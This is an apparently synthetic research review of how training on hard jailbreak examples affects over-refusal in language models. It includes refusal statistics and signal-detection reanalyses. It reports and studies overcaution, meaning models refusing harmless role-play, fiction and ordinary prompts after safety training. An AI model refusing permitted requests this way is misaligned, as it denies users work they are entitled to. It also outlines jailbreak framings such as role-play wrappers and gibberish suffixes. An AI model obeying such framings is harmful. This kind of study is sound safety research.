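# Weighting hard adversarial examples in safety training and its effect on over-refusal

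## Hard examples, refusal training and two kinds of error

Safety training teaches a large language model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, stalking or weapons. A familiar side effect is that the model also starts to decline some harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal or false refusal. Developers usually look for the attacks that still get through and train hardest on those. This is a sensible way to fix weaknesses, but it may also change which requests the model treats as attacks.

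A model with ordinary safety training will usually refuse to explain how to break into another person's email account. It may answer if the same request is placed inside a long role-play, in which the model speaks as a security expert in a novel and the plot needs the break-in explained. If it does answer, the role-play prompt is a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. If the same role-play instead has the expert explain how to choose a strong password, it is a jailbreak-shaped benign prompt, which keeps the jailbreak's framing but asks for something harmless.

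A developer who trains the model to refuse the break-in role-play wants it to refuse because of the break-in, but it could equally well learn to refuse because of the role-play. Either way it correctly refuses the training example, and only its response to the password request shows which it has learned.

### Refusal training

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers give the model a prompt x and a target response y, and adjust the model's parameters so that y becomes more probable. For a harmful prompt, y is a refusal. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

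loss(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token (a word or a piece of one) of the response, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the model already assigns a high probability to every token of the refusal, the loss is near zero and the example barely changes the parameters. If the model was about to comply, the first tokens of the refusal have a low probability and the loss is large.

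Developers mix these refusals with ordinary instructions and helpful answers so that the model keeps its general abilities. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. After training, the two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest refused 75%. Refusal of harmless prompts that merely look harmful also rose above 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of a refusal temporarily rose to about 10% even on an ordinary prompt such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms. Lu and colleagues took their harmful prompts from a general dataset without selecting difficult ones, so these results are a baseline for measuring any extra effect of hard examples.

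### Selection, reweighting and ordering

Concentrating training on hard examples predates language models. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces the practice to face detection in the mid-1990s. Engineers ran the current detector over background images, collected the places where it wrongly detected a face, and added them to the training set. This made training more efficient, because an image detector may process 100,000 background patches for every real object, and nearly all of them are too easy for it to learn from.

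Shrivastava and colleagues made this selection continuous by repeating it at every training step. Their program computes the loss on about 4,000 candidate regions from two images, removes near-duplicates, and trains on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. One way to implement this is to set the loss of the unselected regions to zero, so selection is a kind of weighting in which the only weights are 0 and 1.

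Their method had a safeguard that does not automatically carry over to refusal training. It drew hard examples from both objects and background, so the loss on a neglected class would rise until the program began picking examples from it again. A developer who mines only harmful prompts lacks this correction. If the model begins to refuse the password role-play, that failure never enters the pool. Removing near-duplicates matters too, since a collection of successful jailbreaks can easily contain fifty versions of one story, and training on all fifty counts the same weakness fifty times.

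Reweighting keeps every example and changes how much each one counts:

total loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · lossᵢ

With every wᵢ equal to 1 this is ordinary training. A developer might give all harmful examples a weight of 3, which works much like putting each of them into the dataset three times. Or the weight might depend on how badly the model does on the example. The standard weight of that sort is the focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, introduced for the same problem of too much easy background:

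focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

In this formula, p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and γ sets how sharply the weight (1 − p)^γ falls as p rises. At γ = 0 the weight is always 1. Lin and colleagues got their best results at γ = 2, where an example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.1², or 0.01, and an example with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.9², or 0.81. The ordinary loss, −log p, is already about 22 times larger for the hard example than for the easy one (2.303 against 0.105). The focal weight multiplies that ratio by 81, which makes the hard example's loss nearly 1,800 times larger.

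Lin and colleagues combine the focal weight with a separate class weight, α, which they note balances the classes without distinguishing easy examples from hard ones. The same distinction matters in safety training. A weight on all harmful prompts in effect changes the amount of harmful data, while a focal weight changes the emphasis within it. If an experiment increases both at once, researchers cannot tell which caused a rise in over-refusal. A detector gives one probability per example, but a refusal is a string of tokens, so anyone who applies the idea to a language model must first decide what p stands for. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, has a built-in weight of this general type.

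A curriculum orders training examples from easy to hard, or the reverse, without changing the examples or their weights. Order can matter because training steps usually shrink towards the end of a run and because later examples can undo what earlier ones taught. Ordering is easy to confuse with selection. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, ordered jailbreaks from hardest to easiest and reported the model's behaviour at the halfway point, when it had seen only the hardest half, so the order had in effect selected the hard examples.

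### What makes an example hard

Gupta and colleagues measure a jailbreak prompt's hardness by how often it gets the model to respond harmfully. They sample 64 of the model's responses (rollouts) to each prompt, have three safety classifiers vote on whether each response is harmful, and use the share judged harmful as the prompt's score. They acknowledge that the score is specific to one model and does not show that the prompt is difficult in itself. The score also ignores severity, so a mildly harmful response counts as much as a dangerous one.

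Hardness can also be defined by loss, where an example is hard if the model assigns low probability to the target response. In another sense, the one most relevant to over-refusal, a harmful request is hard if a small change in wording or purpose would make it harmless.

An example that is hard in one of these three senses is often not hard in the others. Some automated attacks append a string of gibberish to a harmful request. Such a prompt may break the model nearly every time, yet no harmless user writes anything like it, so a model could learn to refuse it with little effect on harmless users. High loss need not mean that the model behaved badly. Suppose the model already refuses a request in one curt sentence, and the target is a long, sympathetic refusal with advice. The loss is high because the wording differs, and training on the example teaches style. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and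 colleagues, 2023), a set of short test questions, made its harmful prompts by editing harmless ones as little as possible, so that a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) became one about how to kill a person. GPT-4 refused all but one of these 200 harmful prompts, so they were easy for it even though they differed from harmless questions by only a word or two.

"Training on hard examples" can describe different interventions, and a result about one may not hold for another. For example, giving more weight to gibberish attacks and giving more weight to borderline requests could have opposite effects on harmless users.

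Mislabelled examples also look hard. Suppose 1,000 prompts are labelled "harmful" but 20 of them are harmless. The model refuses 90% of the 980 harmful prompts and correctly answers the 20 harmless ones. A developer who collects every prompt the model answered gets 98 real failures and 20 labelling mistakes. The share of wrong labels has risen from 2% to 17%, and each one trains the model to refuse something harmless. Weighting examples by their loss has the same effect more gradually. Lin and colleagues note that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of outliers.

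Gupta and colleagues' rollout score is less vulnerable to this problem because the classifiers score what the model actually wrote, and a decent answer to a harmless question should pass. But the score depends on the classifiers being right. Taking the majority vote of three classifiers reduces the effect of errors specific to one of them on long role-play prompts, but not of errors they share.

### A stricter threshold or worse discrimination

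*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines a rate for each of two kinds of error. The over-refusal rate is the probability that a model refuses a harmless prompt, and the harmful compliance rate is the probability that it produces something unsafe in response to a harmful prompt. When the harmful prompts are attacks, the harmful compliance rate is usually called the attack success rate. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that refuses everything, for example, has an attack success rate of zero.

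Even the pair is not enough to tell why a model errs. In the example below, which uses invented scores, a model scores every request for how harmful it seems and refuses those at or above a threshold.

| Request | Harmful? | Before training (threshold 0.60) | Stricter threshold (0.40) | Worse discrimination (threshold 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password advice, asked plainly | No | 0.10, answers | 0.10, answers | 0.10, answers |
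| How to kill a Python process | No | 0.30, answers | 0.30, answers | 0.30, answers |
| Password advice in a role-play | No | 0.45, answers | 0.45, refuses | 0.85, refuses |
| Account break-in in a role-play | Yes | 0.55, answers | 0.55, refuses | 0.80, refuses |
| Account break-in with a false excuse | Yes | 0.70, refuses | 0.70, refuses | 0.70, refuses |
| Account break-in, asked plainly | Yes | 0.90, refuses | 0.90, refuses | 0.90, refuses |

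Both changes cut harmful compliance from one in three to none and raise over-refusal from none to one in three. Under the stricter threshold, though, every harmful request still scores above every harmless one, so moving the threshold to 0.50 would classify all six correctly. No threshold can do that in the last column. To answer the password role-play there, the model needs a threshold above 0.85, and it would then also answer two of the break-in requests. The model has come to score the role-play itself. Only this case is a distorted decision boundary in the strong sense, because the stricter threshold moves the boundary without changing how the model ranks the requests.

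A common summary of discrimination, where scores are available, is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 1.0 before training and under the stricter threshold. It is 0.78 in the last column, where the harmful request scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs. Cacioli (2026) explains in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that AUC needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

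A chatbot shows only whether it refused. Signal detection theory, a method from experimental psychology, estimates the hidden quantities from the two rates by assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused, F the share of harmless requests refused, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

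d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The distance between the curves, d′, measures discrimination. The criterion c is the threshold, and a lower c means more refusal. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests, which gives d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. After training, it refuses 95.7% of the harmful ones. If only the threshold had moved, over-refusal would be about 20%. If over-refusal is 40% instead, d′ has fallen to 1.97, and the model has become both stricter and worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

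The calculation is reliable only if its assumption holds. Both altered columns in the table have the same H and F, so they would yield the same d′, although their AUCs differ. The harm in the last column is also confined to role-plays, so an average over all prompts would dilute it. Studies that compute the rates separately for plain prompts and prompts that resemble jailbreaks are more likely to detect it.

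Tests of real models with this method show that strictness can change considerably while discrimination hardly changes. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model before any user speaks. Prompts that told the models to prioritise refusal lowered c in all 13, compared with prompts that told them to answer. Making the instructions more explicit, with a default for doubtful cases, lowered average c from 0.51 to 0.36 while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The models differed widely in d′. Small differences are unreliable because three models were tested on only about 30 requests each and the analysis counts a clarifying question as a non-refusal, but the overall pattern is clear. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold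 of Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates strictness from discrimination in the same way for models that read images, and checks the result by counting changed answers separately for harmful and harmless requests.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's result may not hold for training because training, unlike a system prompt, changes the model's parameters. It could move the threshold, make the scores worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts, or both. Even heavy interference does not always degrade the scores, however. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), the models' internal activity still separated the two kinds of prompt fairly well after a fine-tuning attack, while a threshold fixed beforehand often did little better than chance.

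Comparisons between released models disagree on how closely over-refusal is tied to safety. Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (−0.03). On one test, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe output on 0.30% of harmful ones, while the figures for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Those two models could differ mainly in strictness. But Airavata-7B, at 40.70% and 11.70%, did worse on both measures than Qwen-2.5-7B, at 0.80% and 0.16%, so a different refusal threshold alone can't explain the gap between them. The earlier *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found a much clearer trade-off, with a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between the ranking by refusal of harmful prompts and the ranking by refusal of harmless ones. The two studies used different models and prompts, and several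 models in the Hasan and Biswas audit had so little harmful compliance that it could barely vary between them. Neither study can show how a change in training affects a given model, which requires comparing that model before and after the change.

### What the tests of over-refusal contain

XSTest has 250 harmless questions, each a single English sentence, in ten types of 25. Some use a word with an innocent second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others concern violence in video games, definitions of alarming terms, historical events, or the private details of fictional characters. All of them use words that can sound dangerous. The original Llama 2 chat model, with its standard system prompt, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on words. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly traced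 refusals to sensitive keywords in the prompt.

OR-Bench is larger, and its prompts are closer to the boundary between safe and harmful. Cui and colleagues had a lightly moderated model write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each into five that were meant to be safe. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were safe, and about 80,000 passed. The Hard-1K subset contains roughly 1,000 of these, each rejected by at least three of the largest or newest models. Cui and colleagues also added 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. A typical prompt in the set asks for legitimate ways to protect one's assets from discovery, which is difficult because of its purpose more than any single word.

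Hard-1K was also built by mining hard examples, in this case harmless ones, and it has the weaknesses of that method. Its refusal rates are high because its prompts were chosen for being refused, and Cui and colleagues recommend the full set of 80,000 as a guide to normal use. They also estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are actually harmful. Good models rightly refuse those, so choosing the most-refused prompts will tend to collect them unless a further check removes them. Wu and colleagues go further with their 582 test prompts, using a program that repeatedly rewrites a harmless prompt and keeps the versions a model is most likely to refuse. Tests like these are good at exposing a weakness but are a poor guide to how often ordinary users run into it.

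Some sets of benign prompts vary the framing, so that harmless requests look like jailbreaks. The best known is part of the WildJailbreak dataset. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) created this part by rewriting harmless requests with tactics that real users had tried in jailbreaks.

Because the three kinds of test depend on different cues, a model can pass one and fail another. Learning that "kill" is harmless in a question about software doesn't teach a model anything about role-plays. Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of the harmless prompts in XSTest (Hasan and Biswas), 22.4% of those in WildJailbreak (Gupta and colleagues) and 69.3% of Hard-1K (Cui and colleagues). The studies judged refusals in different ways, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A low score on an older test is also less informative for newer models. In August 2026, Jordan (2026),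 in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated, which makes them less useful for comparing models.

Ordinary questions are an even weaker check. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a model with either of two jailbreak defences refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and programming problems, but the defences raised its refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. A model can also do well on XSTest but refuse many harmless questions that are framed like jailbreaks. One of the models that Jiang and colleagues trained on harmful jailbreaks, without harmless counterparts, refused 7.2% of XSTest's harmless questions and 54.8% of the harmless questions framed like jailbreaks.

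## Fine-tuning on the prompts that most often break the model

The jailbreak-trained model in *WildTeaming at Scale* learned from a general collection of attacks, so we can't determine from its results whether training on harder attacks would have increased over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. They trained copies of the same model on either the hardest half of a pool of jailbreaks or a random half.

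### How the experiment worked

Gupta and colleagues used two models that already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (8B) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3B). They drew 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and measured each prompt's harmful rate on each model. The harmful rate is the share of 64 rollouts that at least two of three safety classifiers (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) flagged as harmful.

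On the 8B model, 2,607 of the prompts never produced a harmful rollout and 5 always did. Gupta and colleagues discarded both groups because each prompt had to provide both a failure to correct and a safe response to imitate. That left 2,388 eligible prompts, compared with 2,488 for the 3B model.

Most prompts in the pool are not very hard. Of those for the 8B model, 10% broke it in at least 60% of rollouts, while 31% did so in fewer than 5%. Since the easier half would add little, Gupta and colleagues report each model's behaviour after training on only the harder half. Every prompt in that half had broken the 8B model at least 6 times out of 64, or the 3B model at least 8 times. The researchers chose this cutoff after looking at the distribution, which they list as a limitation.

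For each prompt in the pool, they picked one of the model's own harmless rollouts at random as the target response. It need not be a refusal, because a reply that stays in the role-play but gives away nothing dangerous can also pass the classifiers. Each prompt kept the same target in every training set, so different responses could not explain a difference between sets. There were five sets:

- Hardest half: the pool sorted from the highest harmful rate to the lowest.
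- Random half: the same pool in random order.
- Control: ordinary harmless prompts, to show what fine-tuning does by itself.
- Mixed hardest half: the sorted pool, alternating one for one with jailbreak-shaped benign prompts.
- Mixed random half: the randomly ordered pool, alternating with the same benign prompts.

Each run went through its set in order, ten prompts at a time. By the halfway point, an 8B run had used 1,194 jailbreaks, and a mixed run had also used 1,194 benign prompts. The runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

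To select benign prompts, Gupta and colleagues instead sampled four rollouts on each of 3,000 candidates and kept a prompt if the model answered at least once, using one of those answers as the target. This rule removes the prompts that the model refused all four times, which are the worst cases of over-refusal. The 8B model refused 17.5% of all rollouts, and the removed prompts, about 9% of the candidates, accounted for about half of those refusals. The experiment therefore mined hard examples only on the harmful side, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues drew them from both classes when training object detectors.

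### Jailbreaks alone

The table gives results, as percentages, on test prompts from two datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. In the third and fourth columns of figures, "benign" refers only to benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The last column covers plain benign prompts.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, WildGuardMix | Benign refused, WildJailbreak | Benign refused, WildGuardMix | Plain benign refused |
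|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| 8B, control | 12.8 | 4.7 | 32.4 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1 | 0.3 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| 8B, random half | 3.1 | 0.9 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| 8B, mixed hardest half | 5.1 | 2.9 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| 8B, mixed random half | 7.9 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |
| 3B, before training | 20.1 | 6.5 | 14.3 | 21.8 | 5.1 |
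| 3B, control | 11.8 | 6.2 | 17.6 | 28.1 | 4.1 |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 55.1 |
| 3B, random half | 0.9 | 0.0 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 43.5 |
| 3B, mixed hardest half | 3.4 | 1.8 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 19.0 |
| 3B, mixed random half | 6.8 | 3.8 | 52.4 | 54.5 | 13.7 |

Training on jailbreaks alone nearly eliminated successful attacks, but it raised refusal of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks from 14–22% to 74–94%. The models also became far more likely to refuse ordinary harmless prompts. Fine-tuning in general cannot be the main cause, because the control runs raised refusal of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

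The choice of jailbreaks made little difference here. With the 8B model, training on the hardest half of the jailbreaks led to 5 or 6 percentage points more refusals of benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks than training on the random half. On WildJailbreak, that was 176 refusals versus 165 out of 210 test prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. With the 3B model, the random half did slightly worse on one test and slightly better on the other. Attack success on the 3B model had already fallen to about 1% with either half, so a better selection could hardly lower it further.

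These runs show that training on about a thousand jailbreaks alone can cause severe over-refusal, even if nobody picks the hardest ones. They don't show that hardness is irrelevant in this setting, because the random half was fairly hard too. About half of its prompts would also appear in the hardest half. Going by the published distribution for 8B, the average harmful rate was roughly 38% in the hardest half and 21% in the random half. No run used the 2,607 prompts that never broke the model, and a developer who sampled WildJailbreak without any mining would mostly get prompts of that kind.

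### The hardest half when benign prompts are present

Once Gupta and colleagues mixed in jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, it clearly mattered which half they trained on. On the 8B model, the hardest half gave lower attack success than the random half (5.1% against 7.9%) but much more refusal of jailbreak-shaped benign prompts (49.0% against 30.0%). The 3B model showed the same pattern, with attack success of 3.4% against 6.8% and refusal of 66.2% against 52.4%. On WildGuardMix, both differences were in the same direction for both models.

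These gaps are probably too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. WildJailbreak's test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 jailbreak-shaped benign ones, each of which at least three people judged harmless. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the 8B difference is about 10 to 28 points for refusal and 1.3 to 4.3 points for attack success. For 3B, the intervals are about 5 to 23 and 2.0 to 4.8 points. These intervals reflect only the variation from sampling test prompts. Gupta and colleagues ran each condition once, and training again with a different random seed might give different results.

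Refusal rates on plain benign prompts don't differ consistently between models trained on the hardest half and those trained on the random half. With mixed data, the hardest half led to slightly fewer refusals on the 8B model (14.3% against 16.7%) and more on the 3B model (19.0% against 13.7%). Any extra over-refusal the hard prompts cause seems to affect mainly users whose harmless requests look like attacks, such as people writing fiction or setting up a role-play.

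How bad a trade this is depends on how many of the jailbreak-shaped prompts a service receives are actually harmful. Suppose it receives 1,000 of them and half are harmful. On the 8B figures for WildJailbreak, switching from the random half to the hardest half stops 2.8% of 500 attacks, or 14, and refuses another 19.0% of 500 harmless requests, or 95. That is about 7 extra refusals per attack stopped. If only a tenth are harmful, the switch stops about 3 attacks and adds 171 refusals, or about 61 per attack. In general, if q is the harmful share,

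extra refusals per attack stopped = (19.0 / 2.8) × (1 − q) / q

The ratio is lower for 3B, at about 4 refusals per attack stopped when half the prompts are harmful and 37 when a tenth are. On WildGuardMix it is higher, at about 8 for 8B and 9 for 3B when half the prompts are harmful. A developer might accept 61 refusals to stop one attack seeking help with biological weapons, but presumably not to stop one seeking a rude limerick. The harmful rate doesn't distinguish these cases because it ignores severity.

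### Stricter, or worse at telling the difference?

Gupta and colleagues did not separate strictness from discrimination, but their published rates allow a rough estimate. Treating every failed attack as a refusal,

d′ = z(1 − attack success rate) − z(benign refusal rate)

For 8B before training, this is z(0.885) − z(0.224) = 1.20 + 0.76 = 1.96. The criterion c is calculated from the same two rates, and a lower c means a stricter model. All figures in this table use WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and its benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

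| Training | 8B, d′ | 8B, c | 3B, d′ | 3B, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.96 | −0.22 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| Control | 1.59 | −0.34 | 2.12 | −0.13 |
| Hardest half | 1.05 | −1.51 | 1.01 | −1.79 |
| Random half | 1.07 | −1.33 | 1.00 | −1.87 |
| Mixed hardest half | 1.66 | −0.81 | 1.41 | −1.12 |
| Mixed random half | 1.94 | −0.44 | 1.43 | −0.78 |

On this estimate, training on jailbreaks alone made both models much stricter and cut their discrimination roughly in half. If the 8B model had only become stricter, it would have refused about 53% of the jailbreak-shaped benign prompts at an attack success rate of 2.1%, but it refused 84%. Strictness therefore explains about half of the rise from 22% to 84%, and worse discrimination explains the rest. The hardest half and the random half gave almost identical d′ on each model, which suggests that the loss of discrimination came from training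 on harmful prompts alone, not from their hardness.

With benign prompts mixed in, the extra effect of hardness differs between the two models. If the 8B model trained on the mixed random half were made strict enough to match the hardest half's 5.1% attack success, it would refuse about 38% of the benign prompts. The one trained on the mixed hardest half refused 49%. Strictness therefore accounts for about 8 points of the 19-point gap between them, and worse discrimination for about 11. On 3B, the same calculation predicts 65% refusal and the actual figure was 66%, so strictness accounts for almost the whole gap.

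The 8B difference in d′, 1.94 for the mixed random half against 1.66 for the mixed hardest half, is weak evidence. Each value has a standard error of about 0.1, mostly because there are only 210 benign test prompts, so the gap is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The control run contained no harmful prompts, yet its d′ fell to 1.59 on 8B, below that of the mixed hardest half, and rose on 3B. Fine-tuning on unrelated data can evidently move d′ by 0.2 to 0.4, which is another reason for caution. On WildGuardMix the mixed hardest half again scores lower than the mixed random half, but by less (1.87 against 1.96 on 8B, and 1.50 against 1.66 on 3B).

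The calculation also assumes that every failed attack is a refusal, and that scores for harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with equal variance. Either assumption may be wrong. For example, a model can avoid harm by giving a vague or useless answer instead of refusing. If training turns such answers into refusals, the attack success rate stays the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth add that d′ depends on which requests the test contains and how difficult they are, so the WildJailbreak values are not comparable with those from WildGuardMix.

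The equal-variance assumption matters a lot here because the criterion moved so far. The scores of harmful prompts might instead be spread about twice as widely as those of harmless prompts on 8B, and about 1.6 times as widely on 3B. In that case, lowering the original model's threshold alone would reproduce the WildJailbreak attack success rate of all four jailbreak-trained versions to within 2 percentage points, given how many benign prompts each one refused, and there would be no loss of discrimination to explain. A wide spread is plausible because harmful jailbreaks vary widely in how well they work. Gupta and colleagues could settle this by sampling many rollouts on each test prompt, using the share of refusals as its score, and computing AUC instead of d′.

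One result on 8B does point to worse discrimination without any such assumption. On WildGuardMix, the mixed random half refused about twice as many jailbreak-shaped benign prompts as the original model (39.8% against 20.2%), yet its attack success was also higher (4.4% against 3.2%). A stricter threshold cannot raise both kinds of error. The rise in attack success is small and could be chance, but a stricter threshold that doubled refusals of benign prompts should have lowered attack success at least somewhat. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* uses the same logic to identify a threshold shift. In all 14 model settings where adding a blank image clearly changed refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, the two rates rose or fell together.

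### How well the paper's claims hold up

That WildGuardMix result also contradicts Gupta and colleagues' claim that attack success after mixed training stays well below the original model's on all three safety tests. For the 8B model on WildGuardMix, attack success was higher than the original's after training with the random half and only slightly lower with the hardest half (2.9%, against 3.2% for the original). The claim is true for WildJailbreak and for ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests on which mixed training brought attack success to 1.7% or less.

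The benign training prompts came from WildJailbreak, so the WildJailbreak test used the same kind of prompt the model had just learned to answer. This may partly explain the good recovery on that test. A developer would care more about how the model responds to harmless role-plays that real users wrote.

Adding benign prompts to the hardest half on 8B cut refusal of WildJailbreak's benign prompts by 34.8 points but raised attack success by 3.0. This contradicts Gupta and colleagues' further claim that mixed training gives strictly better trade-offs than training on jailbreaks alone, at least in the usual sense, in which a strictly better option is no worse on either measure. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the change amounts to nearly 12 fewer refusals for each extra successful attack. Most developers would accept that, since a model that refuses 84% of harmless role-plays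 is hardly usable for fiction, but someone protecting against a catastrophic misuse could reasonably decline it.

A more serious problem for judging the effect of hardness is that the experiment changed the order of the prompts along with the selection. Training steps shrank to about half their peak size by the halfway checkpoint, so in the sorted runs the very hardest prompts had the largest steps. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference between the runs to which half of the pool each had seen. To show that, they would need a run on the same hardest half in shuffled order. The order could have made the effect look bigger or smaller than it would have with selection alone.

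They attribute the extra over-refusal to training on only the hardest prompts, which pushes the model towards refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, while the broader random half teaches finer distinctions. Research outside safety gives some support to the general idea. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three multiple-choice datasets and compared five measures of difficulty with random selection. Random selection often did as well or better. They then grouped similar training examples into clusters and measured how far each subset's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. Subsets that differed more led to lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90, and random subsets always differed least.

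Training on the random half protected the model less well against attacks than training on the hardest half, which coverage alone cannot explain, because broader coverage should have improved protection. The hardest half may consist largely of a few role-play formats, but Gupta and colleagues did not measure how varied the two halves were, and nobody else has checked. A simpler explanation is that the random half may have trained the model less strongly to refuse. Many of its prompts had broken the model only once or twice in 64 attempts, so the model already responded safely to them nearly every time and had little to learn. Both mixed runs used the same benign prompts, so the training against refusal was the same in each. If this explanation is right, a developer could get much the same result with hard prompts by using fewer of them or adding more benign ones.

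### The same kind of training on other models

Both of Gupta and colleagues' models are Llamas. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They wrapped harmful requests in several jailbreaks each and kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. They then trained the model to give the wrapped request the same refusal it had given the plain one, and added no benign prompts. The model therefore failed on every training prompt before this training, though Irpan and colleagues did not rank the failures by how often they occurred. This gave 830 to 1,330 examples per model, similar to the 1,194 jailbreaks in Gupta and colleagues' 8B runs.

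| Model | ClearHarm attack success, before and after | WildJailbreak benign refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4%, 2.1% | 4.8%, 7.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3%, 3.5% | 6.7%, 9.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8%, 33.7% | 1.9%, 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4%, 11.0% | 2.9%, 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8%, 2.9% | 1.9%, 26.9% |

Over-refusal rose by 3 to 25 points on all five models, compared with more than 60 points on the Llamas. The test used only 105 benign prompts, so the smaller increases could be due to chance. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each model and kept the run with the best combined score for safety and for answering harmless requests, which filtered out runs with extreme over-refusal, whereas Gupta and colleagues used one setting throughout. The Google models also started out much more vulnerable, so their safety could improve far more before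 further training would only add refusals.

For Gemini, most of the change looks like increased strictness. Its attack success rate on the WildGuard test fell from 47.2% to 8.4%. Combining those rates with its refusal rates on WildJailbreak's benign prompts gives a d′ of about 2.1 before training and 2.0 after. The starting figure is very approximate because it depends on just two refused prompts. Still, the drop is much smaller than for the Llamas, whose d′ halves under the same formula.

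The training method also affected over-refusal. With direct preference optimization on the same kind of data, with refusals as the preferred responses and harmful answers as the rejected ones, Gemini refused 36.2% of the benign prompts instead of 26.9%, with similar attack success. Irpan and colleagues expected that mixing in suitable harmless examples would fix the over-refusal, but left them out to compare the methods by themselves. They also didn't train on randomly chosen jailbreaks, so their results show the effect of harmful data that the model currently gets wrong, but not whether choosing those failures was worse than choosing other attacks.

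### Choosing repair data by a drop in refusal

Hardness can also be measured from the model's internal activity. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability of refusal from the model's internal activity at one token. In models with weak safety training, this refusal score rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop a refusal cliff and take it as a sign that the model recognised the harm but failed to act on it.

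Their selection method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, ranks training examples by the size of the drop:

misalignment score = refusal score on the plateau − refusal score at the end of the reasoning

They scored 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set and fine-tuned on the 700 with the largest drop. They compared the result with training on the full set and on two other selections, one that used keywords to find unsafe responses and one that used the classifier Llama Guard. The two models were versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

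| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench attack success (8B, 7B) | WildJailbreak attack success (8B, 7B) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (8B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7%, 45.4% |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7%, 42.9% |
| Keyword selection | 21,566 | 1.0%, 2.5% | 5.2%, 2.4% | 40.8%, 43.4% |
| Llama Guard selection | 5,616 | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% | 40.8%, 43.7% |
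| Largest drop | 700 | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7%, 44.7% |

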